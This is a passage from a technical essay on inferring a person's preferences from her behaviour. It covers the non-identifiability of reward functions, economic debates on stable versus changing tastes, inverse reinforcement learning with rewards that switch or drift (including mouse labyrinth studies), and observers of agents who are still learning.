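- The person never makes a mistake. The reward is 1 for whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person always does what she least wants. The reward is −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

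Each of these explanations needs only a few lines of code on top of the policy. A sensible explanation can also be reversed. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, so does −R paired with a planner that flips the sign of every reward and then plans as p does. The reversed program is hardly longer, so an observer cannot use simplicity to tell whether a person is pursuing something or trying to avoid it.

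Opposite preferences can also explain the same ordinary behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds two tens. He has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner gets the money. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but either would lead her to call. Observing Alice's internal states would help only if the observer could tell what each one represented in the world.

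Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd and upside-down explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the right explanation is more complex. They support the conjecture by pointing to how much detail the right explanation would need. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include such differences. Even if the right explanation were as simple as the absurd ones, the observer still could not use simplicity to work out what the person wants.

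### What added assumptions do

A complete policy already includes what the woman would do with the friend away, with the information corrected and with A pointed out. Even if a complete policy is compatible with any reward function, these tests can separate the four accounts because the observer adds assumptions. He assumes that she tends to choose what she wants, that a correction changes her beliefs but not her tastes, and that a Friday without the friend is otherwise like any other. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they specify which wants are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

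In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy under a given reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. P(p) is how plausible each planner is before the observer sees any behaviour. Without P(p) the left side has no value, and the observer cannot update his beliefs about R. Assuming Boltzmann choice with a positive β amounts to giving one family of planners all the probability. Armstrong and Mindermann consider that too strong, because people's mistakes are often systematic, and simplicity alone too weak. They hope that a few modest assumptions between the two will let an observer infer the rest from enough data. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, which suggests that they already share such assumptions.

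An example from Armstrong shows how much the assumptions have to cover. A man orders Sichuan hot pot at a restaurant, says how much he enjoyed it, recommends the place to his friends and comes back for more. This is good evidence that he likes Sichuan hot pot, but much weaker evidence if his boss owns the restaurant. His praise doesn't help, because he has as much reason to praise the food as to eat it. Watching him eat alone doesn't help either, since the boss may hear that he came in. If the owner were his child or a close friend, the evidence would also be weaker, but for different reasons and to a different degree. An observer has to know a good deal about bosses, children and friends to judge how strong the evidence is.

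The same problem arises when someone has manipulated a person. Armstrong and Mindermann mention software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from the sales that the buyers really like the product. The buyers may still be rational and now want the product. They may instead want what they always wanted, and the advertisements have made them act against it. The advertisements could even have overridden their judgement and, by coincidence, given them a new want that their purchases satisfy. The second explanation is usually the most believable, but all three predict the same sales, so an observer who prefers it is relying on an assumption about how wants change.

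### Explaining behaviour with fixed tastes

Economists have argued over whether they should ever explain behaviour by a change of taste. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, describes tastes as intractable, but indispensable because, together with expectations, they determine what people choose. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. On this view, an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes to explain it.

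This is less restrictive than it sounds, because they interpret prices very broadly. In their model, people want market goods only as a means of producing other things, such as good health or the enjoyment of music, which also takes time, skill and knowledge. The shadow price of such a thing is what it costs a person to produce one more unit of it, and this can change while her tastes and shop prices stay the same.

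Someone who listens to a lot of good music, for example, often comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker argue that listening builds up a skill, which they call consumption capital. Each hour of music then produces more enjoyment, so she listens more. With heroin, by contrast, each use reduces the euphoria that later doses produce, so the user needs more heroin to get the same euphoria. If the amount of euphoria he seeks falls only slightly as a result, he takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

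They explain advertising as a change in what people believe they will get. Suppose a dinner costs 20 and a customer expects 2 units of enjoyment from it, so each unit costs 10. An advertisement convinces her, rightly or wrongly, that she will get 4 units. Each unit now seems to cost 5, and she may book more often although neither the menu nor her tastes have changed. They explain fashion by supposing that people want social distinction, which depends partly on what others do. When other people adopt a new style, someone who ignores it loses distinction and has to spend more to get it back.

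Three of the four accounts of the woman's bookings fit easily into this scheme. The friend's information works like an advertisement, and approval works much like social distinction. Even the attention account resembles Stigler and Becker's explanation of habit, in which people keep returning to the same supplier because searching again takes time and effort.

The remaining account, a change of taste, can also be explained as a gain in skill. Suppose the woman has always wanted only enjoyment. At first a dinner at A gives her 2 units of it and a dinner at B gives her 1, because she doesn't know what to order at B. The friend then teaches her about Italian food, and B now gives her 3. The gap between A and B moves from +1 to −1, as in the other accounts, although her tastes haven't changed.

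Stigler and Becker's main complaint about appeals to changing tastes is that they can fit any behaviour, and so don't explain it. They argue that their own approach leads to predictions, for example that older people should respond less than younger ones to a lasting change in their surroundings, because they have fewer years in which to benefit from new skills. Similarly, if the woman's move to B comes from skill, it should be gradual and depend on how often she eats there.

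### Preferences that institutions form

In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) argues that markets, firms, schools and other institutions shape what people want. He says an economist who ignores this can neither predict the effects of a new policy accurately nor evaluate them coherently. Bowles counts any lasting reason for behaviour as a preference, including habits, values and tastes. Stigler and Becker would therefore call some of his new preferences new consumption capital, and in those cases they disagree with him only about words.

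His test for a real change of preference is whether the change also explains behaviour outside the setting that produced it. If a factory pays its staff to cooperate, they may cooperate at work only because of the pay. If they also become more cooperative at home, where nobody pays them, a new preference is more plausible. The first column of the table shows the same test for the woman, with the friend absent.

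In one study that Bowles reviews, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours. Afterwards the participants had changed their views on matters that the tasks never mentioned, from how to organise a work group to the relation between the individual and society. In another, Robert Edgerton compared farmers and herders in different tribes. Farmers in a mainly herding tribe valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes, although they made their living in the same way. Something other than their own work must explain the difference. It may be the tribe's main livelihood, but it could also be some other difference between the tribes, because Edgerton could not assign people to them at random.

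Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, ran an experiment on how markets affect people's concern for others. Participants showed less concern when the setting was more anonymous. Competition also reduced their concern, partly by encouraging opportunistic behaviour and partly because the market itself made them care less about others. Only the second effect counts against Stigler and Becker's view that tastes are fixed, because a person with fixed tastes could still behave opportunistically when it benefits them.

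Bowles also offers a model in which a way of behaving spreads although it serves people less well. People copy a trait partly because it pays and partly because it is common. If p is the share of people with trait x, the shares stop changing when

ασ(p − k) / (1 − α) = b(y) − b(x)

Here b(x) and b(y) are the average payoffs to trait x and its rival y, k is the share of people with x at which conformity favours neither trait, σ is the strength of conformity, and α is the weight of conformity relative to payoffs. With α at 0.5, σ at 1 and k at 0.5, a population in which 80% of people have trait x is in balance when b(y) is 0.3 higher than b(x). An observer who assumed that the more common trait has the higher payoff would be wrong. However, a defender of fixed tastes can reply that copying saves people from having to find out what works, and Bowles notes that it can be efficient for this reason.

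He writes that few of the effects he describes have evidence "that will convince a confirmed skeptic", and that nobody knows how long new traits last once people leave the setting that produced them. He also points out that Becker, in a 1995 magazine column, complained that American welfare payments corrupt the values children learn, which is hard to reconcile with the view that tastes are fixed.

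### Whether data can decide

We cannot tell the two views apart from data when both are stated in their general form. Suppose a person's tastes change, so that at time t she values each option x by a function Uₜ(x). A defender of fixed tastes can define S as the person's accumulated experience and write a single function U*(x, S) that equals Uₜ(x) whenever S has the value it had at time t. U* never changes, and it predicts every choice that the changing tastes predict. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof", and want economists to judge it by how useful its explanations are. Their complaint that changing tastes can explain anything is fair, but it applies equally to unmeasured consumption capital.

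More specific versions of these explanations make different predictions. Suppose experimenters pay people to eat at B ten times, and randomly assign each person to eat with either an enthusiastic friend or a companion who has no opinion about the food. If practice with the food causes the change, and both groups order the same dishes, both should move towards B by the same amount. If only the people with enthusiastic friends move towards B, and they still choose it when alone, practice is the wrong explanation. A defender of fixed tastes could then propose that people learn to enjoy food from their friends' enthusiasm. But that proposal would need its own measure and test, and if defenders answer every failed test by proposing another kind of capital, the approach loses the advantage that Stigler and Becker claim for it.

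*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* distinguishes three models by what stays fixed when a person's preferences change. In the first, only her information changes, while her fundamental beliefs and desires stay the same. In the second, her prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, so can her fundamental desires. If the people in Moutoussis and colleagues' experiment treated a partner's choices as evidence about their own tastes, the first model may be enough to explain why their patience shifted.

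An assistant that only has to predict the woman's next booking can ignore the dispute, because U* and the changing tastes predict the same booking. The dispute matters for judging whether the friend helped her. If she has always wanted enjoyment and has learnt to get more of it, she is better off, because her best available dinner has gone from 2 units to 3. If her tastes have changed, B is 1 unit worse than A by her old tastes and 1 unit better by her new ones, and we cannot tell from her bookings which tastes to judge by.

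## Inverse reinforcement learning when the reward may change

An observer can try to recover both the woman's old tastes and her new ones, along with the date of the change, without deciding which tastes to judge by. This means inferring a separate reward function for each moment, which is much harder than inferring one for the whole record. A fixed reward simplifies the calculation and also lets the observer use choices made at one time to interpret choices made at another.

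### What a fixed reward contributes

Suppose a visitor to a city eats out on two Fridays, choosing a cheap or a lavish dinner each time, and then goes home. If she eats cheaply on the first Friday, she has money to spare on the second. Otherwise she is short. Suppose we also know that she chooses the lavish dinner with probability 27% on the first Friday and 73% on the second, whether or not she has money to spare.

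If her tastes are fixed, we can infer them from the second Friday, when she has no later dinners to save for. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, she prefers lavish dinners by 1 unit. On the first Friday the gap seems to be −1, so the lavish dinner's effect on the second Friday must have counted against it by 2 units. With no discounting, dining with money to spare must be worth 2 units more to her than dining without it.

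If her tastes can change, she might not value spare money at all. She could have preferred cheap dinners by 1 unit on the first Friday and lavish ones by 1 unit on the second. Explanations in between also fit. For example, spare money might be worth 1 unit to her, and she might have had no preference on the first Friday. Without assuming stable tastes, the observer can't work out how much she values the money.

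Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that could lie behind a given policy. They used the maximum-entropy model of choice from the first section. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for a reward that can differ at every step t up to a final step. In this model, three equations connect what a person wants with what she does:

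Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + γE[V_{t+1}(s′)]

V_t(s) = log Σ exp(Q_t(s, a))

π_t(a|s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

Q_t is the value of an action, which consists of its immediate reward and the discounted average value of the state s′ that it leads to. V_t is the value of being in state s, and the sum in it runs over all the actions open to her there. The third equation is the Boltzmann formula in a shorter form. Taking its logarithm and substituting the first equation gives

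log π_t(a|s) = r_t(s, a) + γE[V_{t+1}(s′)] − V_t(s)

An observer who knows the policy still doesn't know V. Cao and colleagues proved that any function ν of time and state can take its place, as long as it has the right value at the end, which is zero if nothing after the final step matters to her:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)] + ν_t(s)

The first term comes from her behaviour. It is 0 for an action she is certain to take, and falls as the action becomes less likely. The second term removes the part of the action's appeal that comes from the states it leads to. The third is the value of her current state, which is the same for every action and so does not affect her choice in that state.

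We can show that any ν works by reasoning backwards from the final choice, where the formula reduces to log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s). Since ν adds the same amount to every action, someone with this reward chooses with exactly the observed probabilities, and the value of her state is ν. The same argument then applies to the step before, and so on back to the start. In the first explanation of the visitor's behaviour, ν on the second Friday is 2 units higher with spare money than without it, while in the second explanation it is the same in both cases.

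### Equations and unknowns

Shehab and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated grid with n = 25 squares, m = 5 moves and T = 50 steps. If the reward can change at every step, there are Tnm = 6,250 rewards to find. The policy provides only Tn(m − 1) = 5,000 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the five moves on a square must add up to 1. The remaining Tn = 1,250 numbers, the values of ν, are undetermined. If the reward is fixed, there are only nm = 125 rewards to find, and the policy can still provide up to 5,000 numbers.

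Having more equations than unknowns isn't always enough, because some equations may repeat others. If the person plans without a final step, a fixed reward gives her the same policy at every step. The policy then supplies only 100 different numbers for 125 rewards, and 25 stay undetermined however long the observer watches. The observer could recover the visitor's tastes because she was about to leave, which made her two Fridays differ for a known reason.

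Cao and colleagues show that, when there is a known final step, the observer can determine a fixed reward up to a constant under two conditions. The person must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and different courses of action must divide her time between the states in enough different ways. The first condition fails for someone whose states strictly alternate, say between weekdays and weekends. Adding c to every weekday reward and subtracting c/γ from every weekend reward would not affect what she does.

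Some policies fit no fixed reward, so an observer can sometimes show that the reward changed. But finding a fixed reward that fits does not show that the reward stayed the same. The visitor's tastes may have changed even though her choices fit a fixed reward perfectly.

A second environment can also provide equations. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people share a reward but differ enough in how they discount the future, or in how their surroundings respond to them, their behaviour determines that reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that an analyst can check directly. As with Amin and Singh's experiments, the result applies to two records of one person's behaviour only if her wants stayed the same between them.

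Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of people is enough when the state includes something that develops regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. A friend whose visits do not depend on the woman's actions is another example. She may enjoy every dinner more when the friend is in town, but she cannot influence the visits, so this enjoyment never affects her choices and cannot be inferred from them. Not knowing about it does no harm until an assistant can arrange a visit.

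### One action at a time

So far the observer has known the policy, but a real record contains only actions. If the policy is fixed, the observer can estimate it from one long record by counting what the person does each time she returns to a state. If the policy changes from step to step, each record contains only one action, in one state, for each step's policy. For example, a single Friday gives an estimate of either 0% or 100% for the probability that she chooses Thai food that day.

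Shehab and colleagues calculate how far such estimates can be trusted. With k observations of the same state at the same step, an estimated probability is, with confidence δ, within

√(log(2/(1 − δ)) / 2k)

of the true one. At 95% confidence this is about 14 percentage points for 100 observations and 4 points for 1,000. If the true probability of an action is 27%, an error of 14 points can change its logarithm by 0.7, and the logarithm is what enters the formula for the reward. The visitor's whole preference was only 1 unit.

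An observer sees a person live through each Friday only once, which is too little data to estimate her reward on that day. He can pool records from many people if he assumes that they all change in the same way at the same time, or pool records from neighbouring Fridays if he assumes that her reward changes slowly or rarely. Developers who train language models on feedback collected over several years have to make a similar choice.

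### Rewards that rarely switch

One option is to assume that the reward stays constant for long stretches, and look for the explanation with the fewest switches. The observer needs the policy at every step, a model of how the environment works, and the discount factor. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm then works backwards:

1. Start at the end of the record and set the value of everything after it to zero.
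2. Find the longest stretch ending there that one fixed reward can explain. Testing a stretch means checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution, and the algorithm finds the longest stretch by repeatedly halving the range of possible starting points.
3. Record the start of the stretch as a switch, and save a reward that fits the stretch and the values of ν that go with it.
4. Treat that switch as the new end, keep its values of ν, and return to step 2 until the stretches reach the beginning of the record.

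Shehab and colleagues prove that no explanation has fewer switches. Each stretch reaches back as far as any fixed reward allows, so no other set of stretches can get further with the same number. It might seem that an unlucky choice of reward in one stretch could leave values of ν that spoil the next. But suppose a fixed reward fits a stretch with one set of end values, and another set differs from it by h(s). Adding h(s) − γE[h(s′)] to the reward gives a new fixed reward that fits with the other set. (The published proof adjusts only the last step of the stretch, which would make the reward vary, but adjusting every step gives the result it needs.)

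In the test, a simulated agent's reward changed at five random times during the 50 steps. The table shows averages over ten reward functions. The score compares the inferred stretches between changes with the true ones. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random guesses.

| Records of the 50 steps | Score | Switches found (true number 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 400,000 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
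| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

The algorithm found every switch when it was given exact probabilities. When the probabilities were estimated, the researchers allowed each logarithm to be off by its margin of error. If the margins are wide, a single reward can fit several periods that actually had different rewards, so a shortage of data makes the algorithm miss switches rather than report false ones. Finding no switch is therefore weak evidence that a person's wants were stable.

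No one person could produce enough data. A woman who booked dinner every Friday for fifty years would produce a single record of about 2,600 choices, but the algorithm needed eight million records in which the same changes happened at the same steps. Even with perfect data, it would report no switch for the visitor, whether or not her tastes had changed. It also assumes that choices are equally noisy throughout. If the woman becomes more careless after a tiring month at work, the differences in reward between her options seem to shrink, and the algorithm reports a new reward.

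### A few shared features

Someone's reward may change every week but only in a few respects. Suppose the woman cares about how spicy a meal is and how much the friend would approve of it, and only the weights she gives to these two features vary. Her reward at step t is then

r_t(s, a) = α₁,ₜu₁(s, a) + α₂,ₜu₂(s, a)

where u₁ and u₂ score each choice on the two features and the α's are the weights. In the simulated grid, two features reduce the 6,250 unknown rewards to (125 + 50) × 2 = 350 numbers.

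Shehab and colleagues do not need to know the features in advance. They put the rewards for each step in a column of a matrix. If every column is a mixture of the same two features, the matrix has rank 2, so they look for the lowest-rank matrix whose rewards the formula allows. Minimising rank directly is very hard, so they minimise a standard substitute, the sum of the matrix's singular values.

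The test of this method used an agent whose interest in two squares, "home" and "water", drifted over time. The method recovered both features, and the rewards it inferred predicted behaviour in grids with new obstacles. In a grid with blocked paths, the inferred rewards had an average log-likelihood of −1.252 (higher is better), compared with −1.250 for the true rewards and −1.324 for a method that assumes a fixed reward. In a grid with squares that were hard to leave, the scores were −1.244, −1.222 and −1.328 respectively. For this comparison the methods started from the agent's exact policy in the original grid, so the scores do not show how well they would do with realistic data.

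The main weakness is that the features are not unique. A weight of 3 on spice and 1 on approval gives the same reward as a weight of 2 on "spice plus approval" and 1 on "spice minus approval". Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, but they knew the true features only because they had built the simulation. With a real person, a label such as "pleasing the friend" is the analyst's interpretation. If the friend also gets her interested in something new, such as wine, two features are no longer enough.

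### Gradual drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, had already combined shared features with slow change. Their features are "goal maps", which give each place a reward, and the weight on each map follows a random walk:

αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + ε

where ε is a random change, usually small, with standard deviation σ.

The researchers applied the method to an earlier experiment in which mice explored a dark labyrinth of 127 junctions and end points for seven hours. One group of ten mice was thirsty, and one end point had water. The researchers selected 200 of this group's trips that followed similar courses, fitted the model to 160 of them and tested it on the rest. The fitted model had one map that rewarded the water and another that rewarded the entrance, which the researchers called home. Water was more rewarding at the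 start of a trip, and home was more rewarding after about six seconds. Mice that were not thirsty had a home map and an "explore" map instead. In both groups the model predicted the test trips much better than methods with a fixed reward.

The method also assumes that the animal plans at each moment as if its present reward will last. Shehab and colleagues assume that the agent foresees its future rewards, since these are part of V_{t+1}. Foresight is plausible for a mouse that will soon be thirsty, or a visitor who knows she will spend more freely on her last night, but much less plausible for someone about to make a friend who will change her taste in food. Neither assumption removes the ambiguity. If rewards can depend on both state and action, each step still has one undetermined number per state.

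A random walk handles sudden changes badly. For a change of size d in one week, the model subtracts d²/(2σ²) from an explanation's log-probability score. With σ at 0.2, if the woman's preference for Thai over Italian falls from +1 to −1 in one week, the penalty is 50. Spreading the same fall evenly over ten weeks gives a penalty of only 5. Her bookings can't make up the difference, because each one lowers the gradual explanation's score by only about 0.1 on average, even where that explanation is furthest from the truth. The observer would report a slow drift that began before she met the friend. A larger σ reduces the penalty for jumps, but the estimate then also follows every chance run of bookings.

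Pooling trips across mice can also make sudden changes look gradual. If half the mice lose interest in water after four seconds and the other half after eight, the pooled trips at six seconds suggest an even mixture of two goals, although no single mouse has mixed goals.

### Switching between recurring rewards

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) proposed sudden switches between a few reward functions instead of smooth drift. Ke, Wu and colleagues extended this idea in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) with a model called SWIRL. In SWIRL, an animal is always in one of several hidden modes, each with its own reward function. Its chance of changing mode depends on its current mode and location, and its reward can depend on where it has just been.

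The analyst supplies the records, a model of the environment and the number of modes. The computer starts with a guess at each mode's reward and works out how an animal with that reward would behave. It then uses the whole record to calculate how probable each mode was at each moment. It adjusts the rewards and the chances of switching between modes to make the record more probable, and repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

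Ke and colleagues first tested SWIRL on a simulated agent that alternated between seeking water and going home, and received water only once per visit. Only the version that included both kinds of history recovered the rewards accurately. The researchers then analysed the thirsty mice in the labyrinth, using 238 records of 500 steps each. Three modes fitted best, and they called these water, home and explore. Stretches in the water mode consistently ended near a visit to the water, although the researchers had not given the model its location.

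In another experiment, researchers measured dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, in the brains of mice wandering around an empty arena. Ke and colleagues inferred five modes from behaviour alone, so the dopamine levels provide an independent check on the inferred rewards. The two were moderately correlated in two modes (0.40 and 0.48), but the correlation was only 0.04 to 0.27 in the other three. The inferred rewards may therefore reflect something in the animal's brain in some modes and be little more than descriptions of behaviour in others.

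*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network to learn which parts of an animal's history lead it to switch goals. In a simulation, an agent became more likely to give up on its goal each time it hit a barrier, with a probability of 15% after one and 45% after three. The network tracked this increase without being given the barrier count. On the labyrinth data, it found the same three modes as SWIRL and predicted unseen records better, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 compared with −0.73.

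The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both models were fitted to data from the same ten mice. Sheng and colleagues also penalised rapid switching in the labyrinth, which partly explains their long, coherent stretches. Because the formula is ambiguous, better prediction does not show that the rewards are right. The mouse results are believable mostly because the researchers knew that the mice were thirsty and where the water was.

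A switching model suits the woman better than a random walk if the friend's influence is sudden and comes and goes. Suppose the observer allows two rewards, one favouring Thai food by 1 unit and one favouring Italian by 1 unit, with a 5% chance of switching each week. In the first section's record of twenty bookings, a switch halfway through makes the last ten about 400 times as probable as no switch does. The odds of a switch that week were 1 to 19 before counting those bookings, so they are about 21 to 1 in favour afterwards.

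Suppose the friend visits for only two weeks, and the woman books Italian both times. A temporary change of reward makes these bookings about 7 times as probable, but it requires the reward to switch and then switch back, which divides the odds by 361. The observer would therefore attribute the bookings to chance, with odds of about 49 to 1. The woman would have to choose Italian about six times in a row before a temporary change became the better explanation. If the observer instead assumes a 30% chance of switching each week, two Italian bookings are enough. But someone who firmly preferred Thai would still book Italian on both of two given Fridays 7% of the time, so the observer would soon mistake chance bookings for evidence of a visit.

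### Dates without causes

At best, an observer using these methods would infer that the woman's reward changed in the week she met the friend, and what it was before and after. The observer would infer the same thing under all four accounts of her move from restaurant A to restaurant B, because they lead to the same bookings. The methods attribute any change in behaviour that the state does not explain to a change in reward, even if it comes from what a person believes, notices or feels obliged to do.

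The mice may provide an example. The water port in the labyrinth gave water at most once every 90 seconds. For the explore mode, Ke and colleagues inferred a reward of 1.0 for leaving the port and 0.4 for staying. They attribute this to the port's design, since a mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by waiting there. The mouse may still want water as much as before but know that none is available. The state did not include the time since the last drink, so the model represented this knowledge as a reward for leaving.

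An observer can reduce this problem by recording more about the circumstances of each choice. Sheng and colleagues' network accepts any information available at the time of a choice, so the observer could include whether the friend is in town. If the switches coincide with the visits, he can predict her bookings better and has some reason to suspect the friend's influence. But he still doesn't know whether she enjoys Italian food more during those weeks or is only being agreeable.

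## Inferring preferences from a person who is still learning

A person's choices can change while her reward function stays the same, because she is still learning what she likes or how to get it. The woman may have booked Thai food for ten weeks only because she had never tried the Italian restaurant. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) give an example of someone still learning how to get what she wants. She is controlling a robot arm for the first time and underestimates its inertia, so her movements are jerky. An observer who assumed that she understood the arm might conclude that she wanted it to move jerkily.

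In these cases the person's reward is fixed, but her early choices reflect what she believed about it at the time. The observer sees those choices but not how much she enjoyed the results.

### Helping a learner

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, used a standard model of trial and error to study this problem. A person repeatedly chooses between options, called arms. Each arm gives random rewards around an average that she doesn't know. Her regret is the total reward she misses by not always choosing the arm with the best average. In the assistive version, she tells a robot which arm she wants, and the robot decides which one to pull. She receives the reward, but the robot sees only her requests.

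The robot could pull the arm she has requested most often if she knew her tastes and made only occasional mistakes, but this rule can fail while she is still learning. Suppose a familiar restaurant is always worth 0.5 to her, and a new one is worth 0.7 on average but disappoints her on the first visit. If she requests whatever has been best so far, she goes back to the familiar one. The robot soon chooses it too, and she never finds out that the new one is better. Chan and colleagues show that the robot can avoid this by making her try every arm occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise following her most frequent request.

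Someone who learns badly on her own can be easy to help. A person who repeats her last choice if it gave a reward, and otherwise switches at random, never settles on the best arm. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last arm gave a reward, and use this to learn which arm is best. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, such a person had a regret of 3.5 with help, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner. This help depended on the robot treating her as someone still learning. When an analyst assumed that simulated learners already knew their tastes, the estimate of their rewards after five choices was worse than the estimate with no data for three of the five learning rules.

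Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a learner can reveal more about their preferences than someone whose behaviour is stable. In their smallest example, one action produces an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are swapped. The observer sees the fruit but not whether the person likes it. If swaps happen half the time, the actions make no difference, and someone who knows this chooses between them at random. A learner who doesn't know this yet and gets an apple tends to repeat the action if she likes apples and switch if she dislikes them, so her second choice is evidence of her taste.

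They also tested wrong assumptions on a simulated grid with 25 possible reward functions, each starting with a probability of 4%. After 181 trials, an observer who assumed that the learner had a stable policy gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. An observer who knew that she was learning, but had one parameter of her learning rule wrong, usually did much better, often giving it 20% or more. Chan and colleagues, however, found that a robot trained to help one kind of learner often made another kind worse off. All the learners in both papers were simulated, so we don't know which of these mistakes would matter most with people.

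### What the observer has to recover

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can be sure of learning when he only watches. Suppose the woman joins a film service and chooses a thriller, a comedy or a documentary each evening. Her true reward R* gives each genre a fixed number between 0 and 1, but she has to watch films to learn the numbers. Before each film, the observer uses her past choices to estimate R*. The simplest version has no states, so the same three genres are available every evening whatever she chose before.

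The observer must assume something about how she learns. One option is to assume that she is a no-regret learner. If a\* is her best genre and aₜ is the one she chooses on evening t, this means that over T evenings

Σ (R\*(a\*) − R\*(aₜ)) ≤ f(T)

where f(T) grows more slowly than T. If f(T) is √T, for example, she loses at most 10 over 100 films and at most 100 over 10,000, so her average loss per film falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The assumption says nothing about how she achieves this.

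The other option is a Boltzmann learner, who makes Boltzmann choices based on her current estimate of her reward. Her estimates approach the truth in the sense that her largest error on each evening, summed over T evenings, is at most f(T). Her choices stay noisy even after she knows her tastes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's error in three ways and add it up over all T evenings. The least demanding measure is how much she would lose by watching the genre with the highest estimated reward. The next is the difference between the Boltzmann choice probabilities that follow from his estimate and those that follow from R*. The most demanding is the largest gap between the estimated and true reward of any genre. The observer succeeds if his total error grows more slowly than T.

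| What the observer must get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best genre | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| Choice probabilities | Proved impossible in general | Conjectured |
| Size of every reward | Proved impossible in general | Proved possible |

### Copying the last choice

The observer can find a no-regret learner's best genre just by copying her. Each evening he gives a reward of 1 to the genre she chose the evening before and 0 to the others.

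Suppose thrillers are worth 1 to her, comedies 0.5 and documentaries 0. She watches two documentaries and three comedies, then thrillers for the rest of 100 evenings. Her regret is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. The observer has to guess on the first evening, so he loses at most 1. After that he repeats her choices one evening late, so he loses as much from each of her mistakes as she did. His total error is at most 1 + 3.5 = 4.5, and in general at most 1 + f(T).

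For the version with states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues claim a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states, if the observer copies her last choice in each state. They use the same argument, allowing one wrong guess per state and a loss of 1 for each. But a wrong guess can lose more than 1 if its effects last. Suppose her first choice leads permanently either to a state where everything is worth 1 or to one where everything is worth 0. If she chooses well and the observer's first guess is wrong, following his guess would lose 1 on every later step. The bound therefore seems to need a further assumption that limits the lasting effects of a mistake.

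### Why the size of rewards stays hidden

The record of 100 films fits other rewards just as well. If comedies and documentaries were both worth 0.9, her regret would be only 0.5. If comedies were worth 0.2 and documentaries 0.8, it would be 2.8. The observer can't tell how much she dislikes documentaries, or even whether she prefers them to comedies.

More data does not always improve the observer's estimate of a learner's preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner who chooses the same genre every time. If the woman watches only thrillers, she has no regret whether her rewards are 1 for thrillers and 0 for the other two genres, or 1/3 for all three. The value of thrillers differs by 2/3 between these cases, so whatever the observer estimates, his average error must be at least 1/3 in one of them. Over T films, that error adds up to at least T/3.

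This result applies to an observer who knows only that her regret is low. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that one who also knows her learning rule can sometimes recover the size of her rewards. Under one such rule, she tries all the genres in turn and drops one as soon as its average is clearly worse than the best. A slightly worse genre takes longer to rule out than a much worse one, so the moment she drops it reveals the gap, which is approximately

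2√(2 ln T / n)

where n is the number of times she tried the genre. With T at 10,000, a genre dropped after 100 films is worse than her favourite by about 0.86, and one dropped after 400 films by about 0.43. The estimate becomes more accurate the more she explores. But a learner who samples at random for a fixed period and then commits to one genre reveals nothing about the size of the gaps, although she can also have low regret.

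Few people follow a learning rule this exact, or one that an observer could know. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) avoids assuming a learning rule and infers the whole set of private values consistent with low regret. For the woman's 100 films, that set would contain all three reward functions above, which reflects the evidence better than choosing one of them.

### Averaging the choices of a noisy learner

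A Boltzmann learner never entirely gives up a genre, so she keeps providing evidence about all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' observer counts how often she has chosen each one and finds the rewards that would produce those shares:

Rₜ(a) = (1/β)(log pₜ(a) − m) + σ/|A|

Here pₜ(a) is the share of her past choices that went to genre a, m is the average of the logarithms of all the shares, |A| is the number of genres, and σ is the sum of the rewards. The observer can't infer σ and β from her choices alone, so has to assume values for them.

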